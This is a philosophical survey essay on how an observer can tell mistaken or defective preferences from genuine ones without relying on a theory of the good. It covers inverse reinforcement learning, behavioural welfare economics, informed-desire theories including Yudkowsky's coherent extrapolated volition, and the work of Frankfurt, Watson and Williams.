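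*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the methods that economists and machine-learning researchers use to explain choices made over time. It treats as unknown how heavily people discount the future, what they want, and what they expect to follow from their actions. Observers can learn about one of these by making assumptions about the others. If they assume that a player who is serving wants to win the game, his choices are evidence of what he believes about his chances. If they assume that people's expectations are accurate, choices are evidence of what people want. That second assumption fails for the man who drinks from a river without knowing it is polluted. An observer who assumed he knew would infer that he minded illness less than thirst.

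Other assumptions concern how people make mistakes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers someone who is still finding out what works, but who does almost as well in the long run as if she had known from the start. In general, an observer can infer only which action she most prefers in each situation, because she need not reveal how she ranks the rest. But if she follows the Boltzmann formula, she picks an option less often the worse it is, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how much worse she thinks each option is. The observer can then estimate her whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often she has been in each situation. The paper acknowledges that people don't satisfy this assumption, because they would have to know the value of every option perfectly.

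*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) discusses learning how preferences relate to behaviour from cases in which the preferences are already known. For instance, researchers might pay volunteers to reach a target and record their mistakes. They wouldn't need a list of biases, but they would have to assume that people make the same kinds of mistakes in their own lives as in paid tasks.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour "resource rationality", the assumption that people make good use of limited time, memory and attention. An observer who accepts this expects more mistakes in decisions that demand more of these resources, and gives more weight to decisions that people took longer over. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim only that the assumption may avoid the problem. It excludes the Joe who thwarts his own wants because it assumes that people use their limited resources to get what they want. The limits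 alone can't exclude him, since finding the worst option takes as much thought as finding the best.

None of these assumptions includes the claim that fruit, or winning, is good for anyone. Most are psychological claims that researchers can test, at least if they take some others for granted. The assumption that people mostly try to get what they want is harder to test, but it seems to be part of what we mean by wanting. If someone avoided cake in every situation, we would have little reason to say that he wanted it. So an observer can use all of these assumptions without a theory of the good, even on the strict reading of that phrase.

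Opinions about the good can still influence the result. Before looking at any behaviour, an observer has to decide which wants are likely, and what she thinks is worth wanting will probably guide her. If she can't believe that anyone would choose to spend his life counting blades of grass, she will explain the grass-counter's behaviour as a compulsion. She is then using her view of the good as evidence, possibly poor evidence, about what he wants, rather than as a standard his wants have to meet.

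### Discarding suspect choices

Economists had a similar problem when experiments showed that people's choices depend on details that shouldn't matter. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses an experiment in which some students were given a coffee mug and asked at what prices they would sell it back. Others were asked whether they would rather have a mug or various sums of money. Both groups could leave with the same things, but the median value was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. A difference this large seems irrational, but it doesn't tell us whether the sellers valued the mug too much or the choosers valued it too little.

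*Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a way to judge what is better for people without asking what they really want. Roughly, option A is better for a person than option B if she never chooses B when A is available. Suppose a student values a mug at $7.12 when selling it and at $3.12 when choosing between it and cash. The rule ranks $8 above the mug and the mug above $2, but it doesn't rank the mug against $5, because her choice between those two depends on which question she is asked.

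Economists can get more answers from the rule by first discarding some choices. As Infante and colleagues explain, Bernheim and Rangel treat a choice as suspect if the conditions impaired the person's ability to attend to information, process it, or do what she intended. If a stack of cakes hid the fruit from Joe, we can't infer from that lunch whether he prefers cake. An economist can often check for such impairments without any opinion about what people should eat, for instance by asking customers what was on the counter.

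The rule also depends on what counts as the same option, which is the difficulty Broome raised about Maurice. Bernheim and Rangel suggest describing an option only by features that would remain if someone else made the choice. A car's colour is part of the option, since a red car is still red when somebody else picks it, but the moment at which the person herself decides is not.

Mistakes are hardest to separate from preferences when people choose differently at different times. Bernheim and Rangel describe someone who would choose one option in advance but picks the other when the moment comes. Some would discard the later choice because they think temptation distorted it. Others would discard the earlier one because they think people properly appreciate a reward only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel say that the pattern of choices can't show which view is right, and their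 basic rule leaves the two options unranked.

Evidence about how people decided may not show which choices were mistakes either. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were presumably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose just after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. Hunger probably made them think more about how filling a chocolate bar would be. But the workers who had just eaten may have thought too little about that. A psychologist can show that attention shifted, but she can't say which group was impaired without a standard for how much attention each feature of a snack deserves. If that standard depends on how much health and pleasure matter, Bernheim and Rangel's test relies on the kind of judgement it was supposed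 to avoid.

### A rational agent inside the person

Behavioural welfare economics tries to measure how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. Infante and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the field as a whole. They argue that most of its practitioners tacitly assume that every human being contains a perfectly rational agent with consistent preferences, surrounded by a faulty psychological shell. Economists attribute inconsistent choices to faults in the shell and try to reconstruct what the agent inside wanted. No psychologist has found such an agent, and Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect that removing errors would leave consistent preferences.

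They illustrate this with a cafeteria example from the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who recommend "nudging" customers towards what they would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise exactly like Joe. He knows how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. Suppose that these considerations don't settle which is better overall. Like Joe, he feels drawn to whichever is at the front. If he takes it, he hasn't broken any principle of good reasoning, so the display could still determine what a perfectly rational Joe chooses.

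If a rational person must have a definite ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, perhaps arbitrarily. Infante and colleagues point out that this ranking would hardly be a preference that Joe had all along.

The objection is strongest against economists who claim to calculate people's hidden preferences. One group proposes that when an unconscious patient's earlier survey answers conflict, the doctor should use a formula to correct them for known biases and act on the result. Infante and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the corrected preferences are the patient's. The objection applies less to Bernheim and Rangel, because they don't claim to find a hidden ranking and they give no verdict when the remaining choices conflict.

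Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that economists can correct preferences without assuming an inner agent. He distinguishes procedural rationality, which roughly concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. On the structural view, a corrected preference is one that fits with the rest of Joe's attitudes, so it needn't come from a better reasoner inside him. This answers the psychological objection, but SuperReasoner's difficulty remains. If Joe's other attitudes fit equally well with preferring cake and with preferring fruit, coherence doesn't determine which the cafeteria should put at the front.

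Infante and colleagues accept that some cases are easy. People who buy energy often fail to choose the cheapest supplier, although every supplier sells exactly the same product. We can safely assume that they would rather pay less, so we can call their choices mistakes. This case is easy because everyone can agree on the purpose of the choice, whereas nothing equally simple determines whether Joe should have fruit or cake.

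### Opportunity in place of correction

Sugden concludes that economists should stop trying to correct preferences. His *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage* defends the view of his 2018 book that opportunity comes before welfare. On this view, an economist asks what people are able to choose, not what they would choose if they reasoned better. If the cafeteria adds a salad to the menu, Joe has more opportunity whether or not he ever eats it, so the cafeteria doesn't have to know what he really prefers.

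This avoids the problem of identifying mistakes, but in its simple form the standard treats any addition to people's options as an improvement. If energy suppliers add forty confusing tariffs, their customers have more opportunity even if most end up paying more. Parfit's addict has more opportunity with an endless supply of the drug than without it. Sugden can say that it isn't an economist's job to protect people from their own choices. But a doctor or a friend may still want to know whether the addict's preference is defective, and Sugden's proposal gives them no way to tell.

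The economist Christian Schubert objects that people sometimes want fewer options in the future because they are trying to change themselves. Sugden replies in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* that his account leaves room for self-development, and that the wish to constrain oneself is less common than Schubert suggests. Researchers can investigate how common this wish is by offering people ways to constrain themselves.

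### Limits that people set for themselves

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) separated mistakes from preferences in social media use. According to a policy brief by Allcott and colleagues on the same research, they ran a randomised experiment in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults aged 18 to 64. One intervention offered people temporary payments for using social media less, and the other let them limit their own future screen time.

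The payments continued to reduce use after they ended, which suggests that social media are habit-forming. Letting people set their own limits also reduced use substantially. From these results and an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. The experiment measured how people responded to the payments and limits, but the 31% also depends on the model's assumptions about how people make decisions.

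By the study's standard, a person has a self-control problem if she uses social media more than she would have chosen for herself in advance. The study used no account of how much screen time is good for people. Allcott and colleagues also found that people pay too little attention to how their current use forms a habit, and are only partly aware of their self-control problems. Hume could criticise someone who expects to stop after ten minutes and never does, because her expectation is false. He would have more trouble criticising someone who knows she will scroll for an hour and wishes in advance that she wouldn't.

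Her case is the one Bernheim and Rangel left open. Counting the extra time as a mistake favours her preferences when she plans over her preferences when she scrolls. The limits give some support to this, since people chose them freely, and few would bother if they thought their later choices were just as good. Someone who always resented her limits when they took effect, and was glad when she got round them, would be harder to classify.

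The results also count somewhat against Sugden's suggestion that people seldom want to constrain themselves. But according to the policy brief, social media and smartphones are among the activities for which people most often report self-control problems, so the wish for constraint may be much rarer elsewhere. Sugden could also welcome the limits, since the chance to set one is itself an opportunity. And a user who sets no limit and spends exactly as long on social media as she expected and intended makes no mistake by the study's standard, however many hours that is.

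## Preferences that would not survive full information

Even a person who scrolls for exactly as long as she meant to might want to spend the time differently if she knew what her evenings would be like without the phone. According to the informed desire theory and many related theories, a preference is defective if the person would lose it once she was fully informed and reasoning well. Her idealised preferences are the ones she would have in that condition.

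In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) traces the idea to John Stuart Mill. Roughly, Mill held that if someone knows two things well and prefers one for its own sake, that one is better for her. The standard can add preferences as well as remove them. A woman wants to marry her high school sweetheart, but would not if she knew how badly they would get on. A man who has no wish to eat pineapple would want it if he knew how it tasted. Hume's test covers the woman, who has a false belief, but not the man, who merely lacks experience.

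### Brandt, Railton and Harsanyi

Richard Brandt gave the most psychologically detailed version in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He called a desire rational if it would survive, or be produced by, "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly brings to mind the available facts that bear on the desire, at the moments when they matter. "Available" facts are those that the science of her day accepts or that public evidence supports, so she doesn't have to be omniscient. Nobody may influence her with rewards, prestige or evaluative language, because Brandt wanted only the facts to affect her desires.

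Suppose a man who grew up poor can't bear to spend money. Brandt would have him dwell on his bank balance, what the money could buy, and how his childhood produced the fear. The fear counts as rational unless it fades after he has repeated this exercise enough times.

If rational desires must survive vivid awareness of the facts, a desire to have dinner with friends could count as irrational. Someone who kept picturing the food in her friends' stomachs might stop wanting to eat with them, although nothing she has learned seems to be a reason to avoid their company. We could exclude facts about digestion as irrelevant, but then we need a view about which facts ought to affect the desire.

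In his 1986 version, Peter Railton asks what a person's fully informed self would want her actual, less informed self to want. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. Railton doesn't ask what the informed self would want for herself, because the two selves may need different things. For example, someone who knew every street in a city would not need a map, but he would want his lost self to have one.

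The economist John Harsanyi distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their "true" preferences. A person's true preferences are those she would have if she had all the relevant factual information, reasoned with the greatest possible care, and were in the state of mind most conducive to rational choice. Harsanyi wanted preferences that a utilitarian could add up across people, so he also excluded malicious ones such as sadism. He excluded these on moral grounds, since a sadist may be fully informed.

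The three versions can disagree about Parfit's addict. Brandt's therapy might leave the craving untouched, because the addict already knows what the drug does to him and thinks about it every day. Railton could allow that the addict would still feel the craving if he were fully informed, but say that this informed self would want his actual self to be free of it. Harsanyi could dismiss the craving because it puts the addict in a poor state of mind for choosing. But he would then have to explain which states of mind are good for choosing, and the experiment with hungry and well-fed office workers suggests how hard it is to do that without a view about how much pleasure and health matter.

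### An extrapolation for all humanity

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes giving a very powerful AI system a standard of this kind for the whole human species. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, when it is actually in box B. Handing him box A would do what he asked without helping him. Yudkowsky calls what Fred wants in this deeper sense his "volition". To work it out, we imagine a Fred who knows where the diamond is, and who is so similar to the real Fred that we hardly notice we are imagining him.

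Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea on a far larger scale. An AI system would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. It would act only where the results for different people agreed strongly enough.

Yudkowsky's way of identifying defective preferences relies heavily on a person's wish to be better. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it to protect others. In fact he hates Steve and has made up the justification, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. If his hatred faded, the decision would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition. He bases this on Fred's own beliefs and aspirations, without assuming that murder is wrong.

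Agreement between people depends on how strong and clear their preferences are, as well as how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one held by 10%. Yudkowsky also wants it to be easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose the system calculates an 80% chance that our distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. That may not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake now, but it probably does justify stopping anyone from destroying the cheesecake that exists.

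The proposal doesn't specify how to do the extrapolation. Yudkowsky says that the system takes in what it knows about Fred's brain and the world, does "something complicated", and produces an account of his volition. He defines measures of how unpredictable or self-contradictory the result is, and of how hard it would be to explain to Fred, but calls them ad hoc. He also admits that if Fred came from a people who had never heard of computers, and spent years learning to design an AI system, different possible Freds would probably design different ones. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* similarly contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist absorbed in an abstract puzzle. If enough education would turn the hunter-gatherer into the computer scientist, it is unclear why the computer scientist's interests should count as what the hunter-gatherer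 really wants.

Yudkowsky proposes that people's volitions should also settle many of these open choices, so that the system extrapolates us as we would wish it to. But the system needs some procedure for discovering those wishes, and its designers have to choose the first one. Yudkowsky wants that procedure to model the social forces that contribute to "niceness". The designers add a value judgement of their own if they decide what counts as nice, but leaving the decision to the extrapolated people would mean running the model before anyone could settle how to run it.

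He wants the system to stop or call a programmer, rather than guess, when the extrapolation becomes too chaotic. He is stricter still about people who claim to know what others really want. If Fred has heard a friend's argument and still disagrees, the friend should stop arguing. This modest version doesn't require a theory of the good, and Fred can check the result himself. But it gives his friends no ground for criticising any preference he keeps after hearing them out.

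### The grass-counter keeps counting

The grass-counter might still prefer counting grass after we told him everything about mathematics, friendship and travel, let him try them, and pointed out that nobody would ever use his totals. In *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, Heathwood (2006) calls ideal desires the "deus ex machina" of the literature because philosophers bring them in to solve whatever problem comes up. He denies that they solve the problem of defective desires.

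In the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. The man supports himself by solving hard mathematical problems for a fee, so he doesn't lack ability. Rawls thinks we should first suspect another explanation for his behaviour, such as a neurotic fear of other people. But if the man really enjoys only counting grass, and nobody can change this, Rawls accepts that a rational plan for his life will centre on it and that it is good for him. Anyone who uses the full-information standard can accept this too.

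Rawls also explains why the grass-counter seems so strange to us. Rawls's Aristotelian Principle holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their developed abilities, and enjoy it more as the activity becomes more complex. Someone who plays both chess and draughts well, for example, will usually prefer chess. But the principle is a claim about human psychology and allows exceptions, so it can show that the grass-counter's preference is unlikely without showing that it is mistaken.

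The alternative is to add a condition on content, so that a preference passes only if its object is worth wanting. The grass-counter then fails, but he would fail however much he knew. Anyone who adds this condition has to say what is worth wanting. They could turn the Aristotelian Principle into a norm and hold that a life is worse if it leaves someone's abilities unused, but that is already a large part of a theory of the good. Or they could list a few worthless activities. If the list includes grass-counting but not stamp collecting, trainspotting or proving useless theorems, people will ask what the difference is, and any good answer is likely to be a general claim about what is worth wanting.

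Accepting the verdict seems better for anyone who wants a standard that doesn't depend on a theory of the good. The test is still useful here because it gives us a reason to look for the fear or misunderstanding that usually lies behind such a life. But if we find none, we have nothing left to say to parents who think their son is wasting his gifts.

### Desires deformed by oppression

Superson (2005), in *Deformed Desires and Informed Desire Tests*, raises a more troubling objection than the grass-counter. She argues that the usual tests, which require full information and the absence of psychosis, don't exclude "slavish" desires that women form under oppression and that help keep them subordinate.

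The philosopher Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife shows how someone's preferences could survive full information. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants, and moves to whatever city suits him. She has hardly any wishes independent of his, and she is happy. She may know perfectly well how other women live and what she has given up. Brandt's therapy might weaken her desire to serve if she dwelt on how her upbringing had produced it. But it might not, because people often keep their attachments after learning where they came from.

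Superson adds the condition that the person appreciates that she is worth as much as anyone else. This condition is inspired by Kant, who held that every person has a dignity that she must respect in herself as well as in others. Superson argues that the features that make a desire deformed also make it irrational for someone who meets this condition to adopt that desire.

The claim that people have equal worth is narrower than a theory of the good. It doesn't settle which lives are best for them, and a grass-counter can respect himself as much as anyone. But it is evaluative, so a standard that includes it does not work "without a theory of the good" on the strict reading of that phrase. A follower of Hume will object that a woman who puts herself second need not be wrong about any fact.

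A person can also appreciate her equality and still want to serve. Nurses and monks devote themselves to others without thinking themselves inferior. If the wife defers because she believes a woman's wishes count for less, she would lose her reason for deferring once she appreciated her equal worth. But if she believes she is her husband's equal and loves looking after him, it is harder to see why her desire is irrational. We would have to point to something in the desire itself, such as her willingness to give up any say in where she lives, and explain why an equal could not rationally want that.

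### Could anyone be fully informed about her options?

In the mid-1990s, Sobel and Connie Rosati each argued that the idea of a fully informed person, which we have relied on so far, may not make sense, at least when the options are whole lives. In Sobel's example, a woman could know what each of her possible first kisses would be like only by experiencing every one of them as someone who had never been kissed, which she can't do after the first.

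Many lives raise the same problem, because what they are like depends on what the person doesn't know. Someone who has lived as a city banker can't then find out what it is like to grow up in a remote religious community and never imagine any other life. A written description might leave out what matters. Even if she lived each life in turn, forgot it before starting the next, and got all the memories back at the end, she would remember the religious life while knowing about the others, and it might look quite different to her.

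Rosati objects that people need certain character traits to appreciate certain lives. A timid person, for example, may be unable to see what a mountaineer loves about danger. If we change her until she can, it is doubtful whether the resulting person's preferences have any authority over her as she actually is.

Informed preferences may also change over time. Heathwood imagines that all his life he has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party, but a week before the party he starts to want easy listening instead. He points out that a fully informed person's tastes could change in the same way, so we would still have to ask which moment's preferences count. By 1982, Brandt himself had concluded that no desire theory could deal with changing desires, and he gave up the approach.

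These objections matter less when the comparison is small. The man at the polluted river needs to learn only one fact, and someone choosing between two flavours can taste both. Some philosophers also ask for less than full information. As Sobel notes, Bernard Williams required only that a person have no false beliefs, and David Lewis only that she imagine the options accurately. But when we ask whether the grass-counter or the Deferential Wife would prefer another life, we are comparing whole lives, a comparison that Sobel and Rosati think nobody could make.

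### Why idealise at all?

Even if a fully informed person is possible, someone who thinks that desires make things good has to explain why her desires should count for more than ours. David Enoch argued in *Why Idealize?* (2005) that such a theorist can't explain this. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Anyone who holds that idealised desires make things good needs a reason for idealising. It isn't enough that the theory then gives plausible verdicts, because many theories could be adjusted to do that.
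2. We normally improve the conditions of a procedure because we want it to track something independent of it. We put a new battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading made it that time, the reading would be right even with a flat battery.
3. On a desire theory, desires make things good, so there are no independent facts about the good for them to track.
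4. The normal reason for idealising is therefore unavailable to a desire theorist.
5. She can't appeal to the fact that people look for information before deciding what is good for them. They do this because they assume, rightly or wrongly, that there are independent facts about value to discover.
6. The ideas that make desire theories attractive favour actual desires. Railton, for example, says that a person's good must not be alien to her, and Enoch takes this to mean the person as she is now.
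7. So the desire theorist should either count actual desires, and accept some absurd verdicts, or give up the view that desires make things good.

Enoch exempts from his criticism philosophers who openly propose to revise our idea of value rather than describe it. Sobel observes that Brandt, Railton, Lewis and Williams all wrote in that spirit, so the exemption covers many of the best-known targets.

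If Enoch is right, the full-information test gets its authority from values that don't depend on desire. People might still be able to apply the test without a theory of the good, just as they can read a watch without a theory of time. But the test could be wrong about what is good, and we would need some other way of telling what is good to find out whether it was. The grass-counter would then be possible evidence that the test is faulty.

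Sobel replies that idealisation does track something independent, but this is what the options would really be like, not their value. A desire formed in ignorance is in a sense for what the person falsely imagines the option to be, rather than for the option itself. The woman who would lose interest in her sweetheart if she knew him better wants a marriage that isn't on offer. Sobel compares idealisation to a careful ice cream tasting, in which the tasters clear their palates and try the flavours in different orders. The organisers have good reasons for these rules even if they don't know which flavour anyone ought to like.

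He also rejects the sixth step. A visitor who asks local people where to eat doesn't see the desires she will form after hearing their answers as alien. Philosophers who wanted to rig a theory to support what they already believed would be unlikely to choose one whose answers are so hard to work out.

Sobel's reply is a good defence of informing people about their options, but it does much less to support the other ingredients of the theories. Harsanyi's ideal state of mind and Yudkowsky's better selves change the person who responds to the facts, whereas Sobel's reason for idealising concerns only whether she has the facts right. His reply also leaves the dinner party unexplained. He asks for an accurate understanding of the option, "phenomenological and otherwise", which would include what happens in the guests' stomachs, since that is part of what happens at dinner. A theorist who relies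 on his reply should probably ask for less than full information, but she still needs a way to decide which facts to leave out. Enoch was not persuaded, and responded in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

### Going back to actual desires

The other response is to stop idealising. Murphy argued for this in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (1999), six years before Enoch's article, at a time when nearly all desire theorists counted only informed desires. He thinks that if Sobel's and Rosati's arguments succeed, desire theorists can drop the information requirement and keep the rest of the theory.

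People usually require desires to be informed for two reasons. Satisfying a desire based on a false belief does nothing for a person, and she can benefit from things she would want if she knew about them. Murphy thinks that neither reason justifies replacing actual desires with informed ones. He argues that the simple theory can account for desires based on false beliefs without appealing to informed desires, and that a false belief behind a desire is not in itself a reason to discount the desire. Fred's case suggests how this might work. We don't need to consult an informed Fred to see that box A is no use to him, because the actual Fred wanted a diamond.

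Sobel discusses a similar proposal by Donald Hubin, on which only basic desires count. If someone is disappointed when she gets what she thought she wanted, that is a sign that she never wanted it for its own sake. Enoch asks why only basic desires should count. That seems easier to answer than his question about idealising, since an instrumental desire matters only because it serves another desire.

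Heathwood, who also defends actual desires, adds that a person may not benefit from getting what only her idealised self would want. A woman who would love opera if she had studied it may be miserable sitting through a performance. Railton can reply that the woman's informed self would know she would be bored, and so would not want her to go.

Going back to actual desires changes fewer verdicts than one might expect. The man who tries pineapple starts to want it as he eats, so he can count as benefiting under an actual-desire theory. The woman's marriage is still bad for her because it frustrates so many of her other desires. The theories disagree when education would change what someone wants for its own sake, as it might for the hunter-gatherer who would become a computer scientist. Murphy holds that this change wouldn't show that anything is wrong with the hunter-gatherer's current desires.

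## Preferences a person would disown on reflection

A philosopher who counts only actual desires can still criticise some of them, because people also have attitudes towards desires. An addict may wish he didn't want the drug. Even if he doesn't mind wanting it, his sister may find the craving horrible. Post-Humean ethics is at its strongest when it bases criticism of a desire on such attitudes, whether the person's own or those of someone judging him.

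### Hume's qualified judges

Hume thought that passions can't be contrary to reason unless they rest on false judgements, but he didn't conclude that they are all equally acceptable. In book 3 of the *Treatise*, he explains how we come to praise and blame people's characters. We may feel more warmly towards a diligent servant in our own house than towards Marcus Brutus, whom we know only from history, without thinking that the servant has the better character. We correct for distance, as we do when we judge the size of something far away, by taking what Hume calls a general point of view and considering how a person's character affects the people around him. In *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume adds that a man who calls someone his enemy speaks only for himself, while a man who calls someone "depraved" expresses a feeling that he expects his hearers to share. Hume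 can therefore say that a man who cares more about his scratched finger than about the whole world is depraved, though not unreasonable.

"Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) treats beauty in a similar way. Beauty depends on feeling, but Hume thinks some people's feelings are better guides than others'. A qualified judge has good sense, notices fine differences, has practised and compared many works, and is free of prejudice. The standard of taste is whatever such judges agree on. Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste a wine. One detects leather and the other iron, and people laugh at both until somebody empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

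We could judge desires in the same way, by asking people who have tried many pursuits what they think of counting grass. Unlike the full-information test, this doesn't let the grass-counter decide, and the judges would probably think poorly of his choice. But we have no equivalent of emptying the barrel to check whether they are right. Hume also accepts that some differences in taste are nobody's fault, as when a man prefers Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty. If the grass-counter says his taste differs from the judges' in this innocent way, they need a reason to deny it. Hume would probably appeal to his view that we approve of qualities that are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others, which he uses to dismiss the fasting and solitude of monks. That view is an observation about human psychology when it only summarizes what people approve of, but it becomes close to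 a rough theory of the good when someone uses it to correct a monk who disagrees.

### The unwilling addict and the willing one

Harry Frankfurt looked for a standard inside the person. In "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), he distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires. He is most concerned with one kind of second-order desire, wanting a certain desire to be the one that moves us to act. A doctor might lack this kind of desire but still have a second-order desire if he wanted to feel a craving for a drug in order to understand his patients, but didn't want the craving to make him take it.

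Frankfurt then compares three addicts whose cravings are equally irresistible. The unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants to refrain, and he wants to act on the desire to refrain. When he gives in, he can say that the craving moved him against his will. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. The third addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

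Parfit's addict would rather not have his craving, so he is what Frankfurt calls an unwilling addict. Frankfurt's distinction between willing and unwilling addicts gives a reason to discount the craving however strong it is, without deciding whether drugs are bad for people. Heathwood's theory can't do this, because it adds up satisfactions weighted by their intensity. Frankfurt's standard would also count against an urge to tidy the house if the person who had it wished that it didn't control him.

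But the standard doesn't count a willing addict's preference for his drug as defective, or the preference of a grass-counter who is pleased to be one. It also doesn't rule out the pill that replaces difficult desires with easy ones, if the pill makes people glad of the change. Under this standard, a user's preference for a flattering AI assistant is defective if and only if he wishes that flattery didn't work on him.

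Some later philosophers ask whether a person would approve of a desire if she knew where it came from. *The impossibility of reliably determining the authenticity of desires* gives the example of Anna, who refuses a minor operation that would spare her the risk of an amputation. Suppose her refusal comes from a frightening hospital visit in childhood that she has forgotten. If she would disown the refusal on learning this, it isn't authentically hers. But doctors can rarely trace a desire so completely, or observe whether a patient really endorses it. *What Justifies Judgments of Inauthenticity?* therefore proposes a negative test, which lets us call a desire inauthentic if we have sufficient reason to believe that the person would disapprove of it on informed and critical reflection. Anna's doctor then needs evidence that she would disown her refusal, but doesn't have to prove that her other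 desires are authentic.

### Why should the higher-order desire win?

Gary Watson objected in "Free Agency" (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires. The addict's wish to be free of his craving adds another desire to the conflict, and Frankfurt hasn't explained why it should have more authority than the craving. The addict might also have a third-order desire to be less puritanical about drugs. If every desire needs the support of a higher-order one, the series never ends. Frankfurt had suggested that a person can end it by identifying himself decisively with one of his desires. Watson replied that this looks arbitrary, and that a person who can do this at the second level could presumably do it at the first, in which case the hierarchy would explain nothing.

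A man whose parents taught him to be ashamed of his attraction to other men may wish he could get rid of it. His desires have the same structure as the unwilling addict's, but many people who would call the addict's craving defective would not say the same of this man's attraction. They would fault his shame instead. They could say that he would lose the shame if he understood where it came from, and perhaps he would. If he wouldn't, they need a standard other than his higher-order desires.

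Watson distinguishes wanting from valuing. A mother whose baby won't stop screaming may feel a sudden urge to drown it in the bath. She thinks there is no reason at all to drown the baby, so her values don't support the urge. For Watson, her values are what she judges worth doing when she thinks calmly about how to live. This explains the authority of her values better than Frankfurt's hierarchy does, because a judgement about what is worth doing is not just another urge. An observer can apply the standard without a theory of the good, since he only has to find out what the mother thinks. She needs opinions about the good, but they can be piecemeal and even mistaken.

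In 1987 Watson acknowledged a difficulty with this view. People sometimes do something wholeheartedly because it is thrilling, without judging it to be best or feeling taken over by something alien. Also, if the man who is ashamed of his attraction sincerely judges it to be wrong, Watson's standard still counts it as defective.

### Williams on reasons

Bernard Williams argues in "Internal and External Reasons" (1979) that someone has a reason to do something only if he could reach the decision to do it by a sound deliberative route from motives he already has. These motives include loyalties, projects, habits of feeling and ways of evaluating things, as well as desires. In Williams's best-known example, a man wants a gin and tonic and has a bottle that he believes contains gin but that actually contains petrol. He has no reason to mix it with tonic and drink it, because a sound route can't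 depend on his false belief.

So far this resembles Hume's test, but Williams counts more as deliberation than finding means to ends. A person can work out how to fit several projects into one life, or which of them matters most to him. He can decide what would count as an entertaining evening, or imagine an outcome vividly enough to lose interest in it.

On Williams's view, a user who knows that his AI assistant flatters him, and is happy that it does, may still have reason to use an honest one. If he also wants to write well, he can reason from that ambition to this conclusion. His preference for flattery conflicts with something he cares about more, even if he has never noticed. If he writes only to be praised, he cannot reach the conclusion this way.

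Williams accepts that people can lack reasons we would like them to have. In Henry James's story *Owen Wingrave*, Owen's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that if nothing in Owen's motives could lead him to enlist, he has no reason to. In a later essay, Williams describes a man who treats his wife badly and doesn't care. Williams says we can call this man selfish, brutal and much else, but if no sound reasoning from his motives would lead him to treat her better, it is a mistake to say he has a reason to.

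It is hard to decide how far sound deliberation may depart from a person's existing motives. Imagination can create new motives as well as reveal old ones, and a moving enough novel might turn the brutal husband into a different person. If every such change counts as deliberation, almost anyone has a reason to do almost anything. Williams thought that the limits of deliberation are vague, and that ordinary talk about reasons is vague in the same way.

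Schroeder (2007) argues in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons* that a Humean can find more reasons than Williams did. On this view, every reason depends on a desire that the action would promote, but several desires can support the same reason. For example, Susan wants coffee and also wants to talk about philosophy, and philosophers gather where there is coffee. Both desires support her reason to go to a lounge that has coffee. If acting morally promoted every possible desire at least slightly, everyone would have a reason to act morally, whatever they wanted.

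An obvious objection is that such a reason would be negligible for someone whose strongest desires favour cruelty. Schroeder therefore rejects the assumption that a reason's weight is proportional to the strength of the desire and to how well the action promotes it. A weak desire could then support a weighty reason, but something other than the desire would have to explain the weight. He still has to show that acting morally promotes every desire, and he acknowledges that this would need a great deal of defence.

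### A coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent version of the Roman emperor Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer. This Caligula has no false beliefs, no conflicting desires and no wish to be different, and everything he does serves his aim.

Sharon Street discusses Caligula in "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference" (2009). She is a constructivist about value, which means she thinks that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. Unlike followers of Kant, she thinks that valuing something does not by itself commit anyone to any particular values. She therefore accepts that Caligula has every reason to torture people and makes no mistake by his own standards, which are the only standards that determine his reasons.

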